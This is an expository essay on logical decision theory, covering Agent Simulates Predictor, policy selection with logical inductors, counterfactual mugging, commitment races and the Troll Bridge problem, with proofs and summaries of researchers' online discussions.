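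### A strong agent and a weak predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem that Gary Drescher posed, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent, but it understands in general terms how the agent decides. Extra power then hurts the agent:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
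2. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can work out steps 1 and 2 without running the agent. It expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. The chicken rule does not help, because it only keeps the agent from knowing its own choice, and the damage here comes from knowing the predictor's choice.

In 2012 Nesov suggested extending the diagonal method to the predictor. Suppose the predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and expects two boxes if it fails. If the predictor is sound, it expects one box only when the agent takes one. A new clause makes the agent take both boxes if it can prove within M steps that the predictor expects one box. A proof that short would make the sound predictor wrong, so the agent never finds one. The agent may still be able to prove "if I take one box,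 the predictor expects one box", which is all it needs to compare its actions. Nesov hoped that this would also keep the agent simple enough for the predictor to analyse.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply predict that such an agent takes both boxes. Nesov replied that the predictor is supposed to expect one box, and that the agent is supposed to be unable to infer this within M steps. Wei Dai wrote that neither he nor Slepnev understood the answer. If the predictor expects one box, a record of its run proves this, and the proof is about as long as the run. An agent that checks all proofs up to that length must find it. Wei Dai could not see how the clause would stop the agent from finding the proof, except by making the predictor expect two boxes.

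Nesov answered that the agent finds a short proof of the conditional and acts on it long before it could simulate the predictor, and that M is tiny compared with what the agent could do. This reply works only for a suitable M. Suppose the agent needs 1,000 steps to prove the conditional and a million to simulate the predictor. With an M of 10,000, the plan is at least possible. With an M of ten million, the agent would find any record of the predictor expecting one box and would take both, so a sound predictor could not expect one box. A guard that was too long only wasted time in the problem with the two bills, but here it costs the agent a million dollars.

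Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents to which it should be unpredictable, and called this a potentially "show-stopping" problem. Nesov replied that the post collected uses of one trick and did not offer a complete algorithm, and that the question belonged with his open problem about making facts unpredictable in general. Another open problem he listed was to prove that the agent and the predictor would settle on one box.

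### Acting before the predictor has finished

Policy selection handles the same problem without a clause about the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs the market to stage g(n), where f(n) is well below g(n) and g(n) is below n. If f(n) is log₂ n and g(n) is √n, then for problem 1,500,000 the agent chooses its policy at stage 20, the predictor makes its prediction at about stage 1,225, and the agent acts at stage 1,500,000.

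The predictor has enough time to reproduce the agent's choice of policy, including any exploration. When the agent explores a policy of taking both boxes, it finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000. When it explores a policy of taking one box, it gets $1,000,000. The early market learns this difference, so the agent chooses the policy of taking one box. By stage 1,500,000 the agent can calculate exactly what the predictor did, but it still follows its policy and takes one box.

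If f(n) were n/2, the agent would choose its policy at stage 750,000, when the market could already have computed the prediction. The predictor could not foresee the agent's explorations, so taking both boxes would look $1,000 better and the agent would end up with $1,000. Both repairs therefore contain a number that has to stay small relative to the predictor's computing time, and neither M nor f can be set safely without some idea of that time. But policy selection does answer Wei Dai's question about opponents. Nobody has to tell the agent where the predictor is, because the early market does not yet contain the results of computations that take too long.

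Demski also considers a predictor that fills the box if it estimates at least a 95% chance that the agent will take one box. The best policy is then to take one box with a probability slightly above 95%. At 96%, the agent averages $1,000,040, which is $40 more than it would get by always taking one box. This gain disappears if the predictor's estimate falls below 95% in even one game out of 25,000. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its estimate, each extra percentage point adds $10,000 to the box and costs the agent $10, so the agent always takes one box.

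An agent that searches for proofs cannot easily copy this method. A comment under *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor that reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and an agent that reasons in PA. If the agent could search only briefly, it would see that taking one box leaves a short proof for the predictor to find, and it would take one box. The difficulty is to build an agent that stops early here and thinks longer on other problems. It would have to stop at a point that meets two conditions:

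- It is early enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could still foresee an immediate choice.
- It is late enough for the agent to have checked that the predictor proves nothing false in the time it has, so that taking both boxes can never yield both prizes.

The comment argues that Löb's theorem for bounded proofs makes it very unlikely that any such point exists. A logical inductor probably has one, because it can learn from experience to trust a predictor that uses stronger axioms without having to prove those axioms sound.

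Sometimes no cut-off is early enough. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is worse for the agent than not planting them, but better than never existing. If the early market has not yet settled whether the agent exists, policy selection treats the creator like the weak predictor, and the agent plants the flowers. But a designer may well give the market axioms about the agent, or the agent's sense data, from the start. The market can then establish that the agent exists before the agent chooses any policy, which removes the reason to plant flowers.

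### A coin toss made of arithmetic

Counterfactual mugging shows what a designer gives up by choosing one cut-off function over another. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100.

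With a logical coin, Omega looks at a distant digit of π and treats an even digit as heads. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that a designer who gives even odds on the millionth digit today would want the agent's program to pay later, even when it has a proof that the digit is even, although given that proof, this looks like having to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

Under policy selection, the agent learns to pay if the market cannot predict the digit by stage f(n). A slower-growing f therefore covers easier coins, but it also leaves the choice of policy to a cruder market for longer. Suppose that the market's judgement of policies becomes sensible at stage 1,000, and compare a coin that the market can compute by stage √n with an easier one that it can compute by stage (log₂ n)²:

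| f(n) | First problem with a sensible policy | Pays for the √n coin | Pays for the (log₂ n)² coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 2,000 | no | no |
| Cube root of n | 1,000,000,000 | yes | no |
| log₂ n | about 10³⁰¹ | yes | yes |

If the market can compute the coin's outcome by stage 50 on every problem, any f that keeps growing eventually exceeds 50, and the agent stops paying.

The figure of 1,000 is made up, and nobody knows the real one. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski writes that logical induction gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs at short times. If f(n) = log₂ n, the inductor whose prices are all zero on day 23 would use those prices to choose the policy for problems 8,388,608 through 16,777,215.

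It is not obvious, however, that an agent should pay when the logical coin is easy to analyse. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that if the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. One reply is that Omega could compare "if the digit is even, the agent pays" with "if the digit is even, the agent does not pay", and accept whichever has the shorter proof. But another commenter asks why an agent should lose money just because somebody finds a very short proof about the digit. The reply is that a logical coin may have to be harder to analyse than the agent. If the coin were as simple as "1 ≠ 1", an agent would have known the result from the start and would never have wanted to commit to paying.

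*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with Demski, considers the case where the market's prices already reflect the digit when the policy is chosen. If the digit is even, the agent chooses to refuse. If it is odd, the agent can adopt a policy of paying at no cost, since Omega will never ask it to pay. If Omega only checks what this policy does when shown an even digit, the agent gets $10,000 for every odd digit and never pays. This averages $5,000, slightly more than the policy of always paying.

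Omega might instead try to imagine a world where the digit is even and the agent's calculations also come out even. The market's traders compute π in countless ways, some heavily disguised, so Omega cannot alter them all consistently. Suppose the digit is odd and there are two markets whose prices both reflect this. In one, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations Omega fails to recognize, so the market still predicts an odd digit in Omega's altered world, its agent agrees to pay, and Omega rewards it. In the other, Omega does change the traders' calculations, so the agent refuses to pay and gets nothing. The post treats the problem as unfair because the reward depends on how the agent calculates rather than on what it does. That weakens the case for slowing f down just to cover easier coins.

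The post also discusses how long the agent should think before choosing a policy. Suppose the agent wins $2 if a bit is 1, but only if it would pay $1 if the bit were 0. Before choosing, it may look at a hint that is right 75% of the time. Always agreeing to pay is worth 50 cents on average. Agreeing only when the hint is 1 is worth 62.5 cents, because the agent avoids the bets it will probably lose. The agent should look at the hint first if Omega leaves the hint unchanged when it imagines the bit coming out differently. If Omega changes the hint as well, the agent should choose without looking.

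In general, the agent should learn everything that Omega holds fixed, and nothing else, before it commits. But f separates facts only by how long they take to compute. Some harmless facts are slow to compute and some harmful ones are quick, so no choice of f can implement this rule exactly.

### How fast should f grow?

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", though one that solves more problems at once than any other known trick. It works only if the agent chooses its policy after the market's prices have become sensible and before they reflect the facts that the agent should not react to. The post gives no method for finding that moment. Each stage of the market gives a different estimate of what would follow from a policy, and there is no particular reason to treat any one of these estimates as the correct one.

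In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like Agent Simulates Predictor at the beginning and decide then what to do about them. Demski replied that the market's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognize such problems. Paul Christiano asked what the design added to UDT 2, an earlier proposal in which the agent also chooses a program as its policy and decides for itself how long to think first. Demski answered that policy selection, unlike UDT 2, is exactly defined, but did not expect it to solve any problem that UDT 2 would get wrong.

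Years later Richard Ngo proposed using the cut-off function twice. The market at stage f(f(n)) would decide how the market at stage f(n) chooses the policy, and the policy would then act on the prices at stage n. *Predictable Exploration* had already considered such a hierarchy and the question of which stage is the earliest that can safely have any power. The question is hard because applying f twice can select a market that has traded very little. If n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and f is the base-2 logarithm, f(n) is 1,000 and f(f(n)) is 9, so a market with nine days of trading would decide how the policy is chosen.

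Demski thought it better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that reacts to too much may miss chances to cooperate.

Martín Soto, who had tried extra stages with Demski, replied that adding stages does not remove the trade-off. Each stage further protects the agent from harmful knowledge but also leaves more silly decisions to a very early market. Soto called the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable", because a market is too chaotic until it has learned enough, but loses the benefits of ignorance if it learns too much. Stopping at the right point requires already knowing which facts to learn, and that knowledge can come only from having thought about them or from lucky starting beliefs. Soto accepts that some choices of f may work better than others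 in the actual world. The argument excludes only a rule for choosing f that works in every world.

### Races to decide first

Soto argued at length in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024) that letting an action depend on a piece of information helps an agent respond well to it, but also gives others a way to exploit the agent. In the game of chicken, a driver who swerves whenever the other is committed to going straight avoids every crash, but gives the other driver a reason to commit.

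Policy selection makes f part of this contest. If one driver chooses a policy at stage log n and the other at stage log log n, the second driver commits first, and the first can see this and swerve. Both designers therefore have reason to choose a slower-growing f, and if both agents commit to going straight while they know almost nothing about each other, they crash. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes this as a race "to make the most uninformed decision". It suggests that agents might have to learn from experience when to ignore information, because a fixed set of starting beliefs gives two agents no common ground.

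Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it learns everything and responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the question was whether an action should depend on a fact, not whether the agent should know it. Policy selection fits this description, since the policy has access to all the prices at stage n. But the agent's early beliefs still have to determine how the policy uses those prices, and Soto sees no rule for this that is independent of those beliefs. Two agents with different early beliefs can choose policies that clash.

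Another commenter proposed a fixed rule that needs no cut-off function. When evaluating policies, the agent would use the results of all its calculations and ignore only its observations of the outside world, so it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay up in a bet on a logical coin that it had already computed, but the commenter accepts this loss because such bets seem rare. It would presumably also take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor, where it learns the prediction by calculation.

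Soto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between calculation and observation. Soto worries more that other agents may not follow the same rule, and may commit early to exploit those that do. The commenter asked for a realistic bargaining problem in which ignoring the results of calculations helps an agent. The commenter also kept to the proposal, preferring to lose some value rather than accept the complications of ignoring logical facts.

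## The Troll Bridge problem

Policy selection does well on most of the problems Demski tried it on, but it fails on the Troll Bridge problem. The problem is due mainly to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, and Demski wrote it up in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, with the agent on it, if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic or an exploration step. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up. The outcome depends on the agent's safeguard as well as its action.

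### A bridge that depends on the agent's logic

In the logical version, the troll acts if PA is inconsistent:

```
def U():
    if A() == "stay": return 0
    if PA proves a contradiction: return -10
    return 10

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10"
       or PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0": return "cross"
    else: return "stay"
```

A is a shortened form of modal UDT. Staying has utility 0, so A crosses if it can prove that crossing has utility of at least 0. A has an implicit chicken rule, because a proof that A stays would also prove that crossing has utility 10, and A would then cross.

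PA is consistent, so any program that crosses gets 10. But A stays. Let X be the statement "A() = cross → U() = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that A crosses.
3. By its code, A crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0.
4. Either theorem conflicts with X, so PA proves that A does not cross.
5. But A crosses because its search found a proof. PA can check that proof and follow the rest of the code, so PA also proves that A crosses.
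6. PA therefore proves a contradiction, the troll blows up the bridge, and U returns −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 derive X from the assumption that PA proves X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

If PA also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0, it would have proved that A doesn't cross. A would then cross, so PA would have proved a falsehood. A therefore finds neither proof and stays.

The order of the two assumptions matters. Demski's write-up first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. Stuart Armstrong objected that this is not valid in general, because PA cannot always derive "if P, then Q" from "if P, then □Q → Q". The argument above avoids this problem because the assumption that the agent crosses ends at step 6, before Löb's theorem is needed.

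A proof-based agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it is unsurprising that A avoids a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. Demski objects that A is certain the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

Eisenstat first presented the problem, without the troll, in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. The post calls the faulty reasoning "causally backwards" because the proof search causes the action, but the proof of X starts from the action and infers what the search must have found. In a causal diagram, one can cut the links between an action and its causes before working out the action's effects. According to the post, logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent.

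Limiting the proof search does not help. If A checks only proofs of up to n symbols, the misleading proof's length is proportional to log n, so raising n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 at most roughly doubles that length. PA can also prove that crossing yields 10, by tracing A's computation to the end and showing that A stays, but that proof is longer than n symbols.

### An agent that can weigh risks

An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better, since it can accept a small risk. Demski's version crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. If the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, crossing should be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98.

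But the agent's probabilities have to respect proofs. Suppose again that PA proves X, the statement that crossing leads to −10. Crossing then has an expected utility of −10, so if the agent crosses, the first rule must have made it cross, and the troll acts. A proof of X would therefore imply X, so PA proves X by Löb's theorem, and the agent stays.

This argument does not depend on the size of the loss. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, notes that the agent would still refuse to cross if the loss from an explosion and its prior probability were both 0.0001. Casper pairs the problem with spurious proofs, which can mislead an agent that obeys proofs about its own actions. An agent willing to defy such proofs is instead vulnerable to the troll. Demski calls this a catch-22 and thinks that simply dropping the chicken rule would be worse, because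 spurious proofs are much more common than trolls.

### Learning to cross, and then stopping

An agent that faces the bridge repeatedly could try crossing now and then to see whether the bridge holds. However, exploration is also a bad reason to cross. Demski, posting as abramdemski in December 2017, described this version for the policy-selection agent:

```
def U(n):
    if A(n) == "stay": return 5
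    if explore(n): return 0
    return 10
```

Here explore(n) is the agent's own exploration clause for round n. An agent that explores in 1% of rounds, picking each action half the time when it does, averages about 9.9 per round if it normally crosses and about 5 if it normally stays.

An agent that starts out expecting an explosion crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time, which confirms its belief. A reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without reasoning logically, can get stuck in the same way. But if it starts out optimistic, it crosses from the first round and keeps crossing. Demski does not consider getting stuck this way the real Troll Bridge problem, because it depends on the starting belief.

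For an agent that reasons logically, a good starting belief is not enough. Let Y(n) be "A(n) = cross → U(n) = 0".

1. Suppose that for some large n, the market has seen a proof of Y(n) by stage f(n), when it chooses the policy.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses in round n.
3. The agent is either exploring or following the chosen policy. The market has seen the proof, so it values crossing at 0 and staying at 5, and it chooses a policy of staying.
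4. The agent is therefore exploring, and U(n) is 0.
5. So for large n, a proof of Y(n) by stage f(n) makes Y(n) true. By Löb's theorem, Y(n) is provable for all large n, and the market eventually sees the proof.

The agent may have crossed safely a million times by then. After that, it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up each time, so the new evidence is consistent with the proof. One reader objected that an agent with limited computing power might never find the proof. Demski replied that "provable" here should mean that the agent's own search can find a proof, and that the argument then works under some extra assumptions, using Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem.

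A slower cut-off function only delays the failure. Suppose that one proof covers all large n and reaches the market at stage 5,000. The agent then stops crossing at round 10,000 if f(n) = n/2, at round 25,000,000 if f(n) = √n, and at about round 10¹⁵⁰⁵ if f(n) = log₂ n. In practice the agent would never reach that last round, but a market with fewer than 5,000 stages of trading would choose all its policies. In counterfactual mugging, a slower f had a permanent benefit, because the agent paid even when the coin was easier to predict. In Troll Bridge, only an f that stops growing can keep the proof out forever, and then the market that chooses the policies stops learning.

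One reader suggested that the agent could notice where its reasoning was heading and stop thinking. Demski objected that the harmful proof is short, while the market's beliefs take a long time to become sensible, so the agent may well find the proof before it can judge whether to stop.

### Is refusing a mistake?

The proof for the logical version depends on the last line of A's code. Armstrong noted that if the "else" clause returned "cross", A could cross without having proved anything, and step 3 would fail. Demski gave two replies:

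- It would be worrying if the agent's good sense depended on its default action, because a designer has no way of knowing in advance which default is safe.
- The troll can adapt, by also blowing up the bridge whenever the agent reaches its "else" clause. The agent then no longer reasons as if it controlled the consistency of PA, but it still rejects crossing for a circular reason.

Armstrong then proposed an agent that considers every possible utility for both actions. This agent always finds the proof that staying has utility 0, so its default is irrelevant. Armstrong expected the Löbian proof to fail for this agent, but Demski showed that it still works, and Armstrong agreed.

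Other readers thought the agent was right to refuse. One restated its reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is good, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge will blow up. The step from proving consistency to being inconsistent is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Levine describes as the special case of Löb's theorem for a contradiction. Another reader argued that if an agent with this source code crossed, PA really would be inconsistent. On this view, the agent correctly understands what kind of agent it is and isn't at fault for wanting a certainty that nobody can have.

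Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect further mistakes after a move that looks bad for independent reasons. The error is to call the move bad only because of the mistakes that would follow, and to expect those mistakes only because the move is bad.

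By that standard, the proof-based agent may not be making a mistake. It has an independent reason for caution, since it never takes a risk without proof and can't prove that the bridge is safe. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk and its certainty that the bridge would blow up rests only on the circular proof. This distinction seems right, and it makes the probabilistic version of the problem the more serious one.

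Another commenter argued that an observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge may correctly infer that its logic is inconsistent, but that the agent, when deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause, and crossing does not cause an inconsistency. Demski agreed and compared the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard example in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that treats its own action as evidence refuses to smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion.

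Paul Christiano doubted the proof for the learning version. In a comment on the 2017 post, he suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that the answer may depend on how the market handles proofs. If prices jump to 100% as soon as a sentence is proved, a proof that crossing is bad would ruin the trader at once, and step 3 of the learning proof holds. If prices rise quickly but not immediately, the delay might block the argument. Demski expected the result to be the same but agreed that someone should check.

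### Loosening the link between proof and belief

*Passing Troll Bridge* reports the check, using payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. It finds that a market whose prices jump to 100% probably does lead the agent to refuse to cross. The standard logical inductor can also fail, because of a gap in its budget rule.

That rule limits how much each trader can lose. Once a sentence is proved, its shares can't lose money, so the rule lets a trader buy any number of them. A trader with a few cents can wait for the proof, order the largest number of shares it can name, and overwhelm everyone else, including Christiano's rich trader. A proof that crossing is bad therefore makes the market assign that claim a high probability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which a rich trader keeps an agent from taking the ten. The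 same strategy would defeat that trader once there was a proof that taking the ten pays 10.

The post's solution is to cap the number of shares a trader can move at one time, based on the money it has left. PA and its theorems stay the same, but a new proof no longer settles the price immediately.

The designer then adds an "enforcer", a trader with a large starting budget that bets on safe crossings. It starts to buy when the price falls below 51 cents, and would spend its whole budget by the time the price reached 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, the market values crossing at more than 0.505, compared with 0.5 for staying, so the agent crosses even if there is a proof that crossing is bad. "If X is provable, then X is true" therefore fails, and Löb's theorem, which needs it as a premise, doesn't apply.

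The enforcer also makes money on average. If 1% of crossings end in an explosion, a share that it buys for 51 cents is worth 99 cents on average. Its opponents can overpower it only with a run of lucky explosions, which becomes less likely as its starting budget grows. The post does not prove this step, but relies on an expected extension of "gambler's ruin", the result that a gambler who keeps playing at unfavourable odds eventually goes broke. The argument also assumes that reports of explosions don't reach the market more readily than reports of safe crossings, which is true if the agent sees its payoff after every round.

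This solution adds several tunable parameters, including the enforcer's budget, the day it starts trading and the prices at which it buys. The budget can be set higher than necessary, much like a proof limit. But the price of 51 cents depends on the value of staying, and a designer who installs an enforcer must already know that crossing is the right answer.

The capped market is also no longer a logical inductor. Suppose a proved sentence trades at 99.9 cents. In the standard market, traders can buy without limit until the gap closes. Under the cap, the gap closes more slowly, and some fast traders can exploit the market by placing rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. The market is guaranteed to resist only traders whose bets stay below their remaining wealth plus a constant. According to the post, every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds, because the traders in those proofs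 either meet this condition or can be modified to meet it. The post calls its solution "horribly hacky" and says the right one will probably not need exploration steps.

Demski raised a different objection in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). Tightening the link between proofs and prices improves the agent's beliefs, because it removes a way for others to take its money. In Troll Bridge, however, it makes the agent's decisions much worse, and the theory of belief gives no reason to leave the link loose in this one case.

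*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the agents' logic so that they do not always know whether they know something, which removes one of the conditions for Löb's theorem. An agent that searches for PA proofs can't make this change, because if PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable.

### Keeping two estimates apart

Demski's proposal in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* changes how the agent uses its proofs and beliefs, but not the proofs and beliefs themselves. The agent has two estimates for each action. The conditional estimate is what the agent expects given that it takes the action, and it must be consistent with the agent's proofs. The agent decides using the counterfactual estimate, which it learns from experience and which can contradict its proofs.

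Suppose this agent has a proof that crossing is bad. Its conditional estimate for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual estimate can stay at 10, so the agent may cross because it expects to benefit. Since this is a good reason to cross, the bridge holds and the supposed proof was wrong. The Löbian argument therefore fails, the agent finds no such proof, and in practice the two estimates agree.

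The two estimates need to agree because, as Demski argues separately, a bookmaker can take guaranteed money from any agent whose estimates differ. The open problem is to find rules that make the estimates converge through experience but still allow them to differ in a hypothetical case like this one. Demski had not constructed such rules when the post appeared.

The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two estimates differ. Demski argues that this would no longer be a dilemma. The troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by the conditional estimate, and agents that do never cross, so no agent could cross safely. The same is true if the troll requires a record of safe crossings, because no agent can build one without crossing first.

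### Could a world target a threshold?

The logical troll doesn't read the agent's code. It checks only whether PA is inconsistent, which is when a chicken rule, explicit or implicit, would trigger. The actual payoffs are fair, since every program that crosses gets 10. The exploration version is less fair because the troll looks at why the agent crossed and really does blow up the bridge.

Demski treats exploration as closely related to the chicken rule, and a troll can punish it in the same way. A troll that runs the agent's own exploration clause targets a threshold and works for every value of ε.

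An agent can more easily get past a troll that uses its own threshold rather than the agent's. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while the market's probability of crossing is below 1%, and the agent explores when this probability falls below 2%. While the agent habitually stays, the probability settles near 2%, so the troll doesn't blow up the bridge when the agent explores. The agent sees that crossing gives a reward of 10 and learns to cross.

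A world can also penalize a low proof limit. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects, though no proof of up to k symbols shows that it does. Suppose action 2 gives a reward of 5, and action 1 gives 10 if that program defects. An agent whose search stops well short of k symbols can't prove that action 1 gives 10, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. An agent with a high enough limit can find the proof and get 10. A longer search solves this problem by finding the missing proof, but it does not remove the proof that misleads the agent at the bridge.

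A world could also read the limit from the agent's code and set a larger k each time the designer raised the limit. But such a world would be unfair in the usual sense, because it would reward agents according to their source code.
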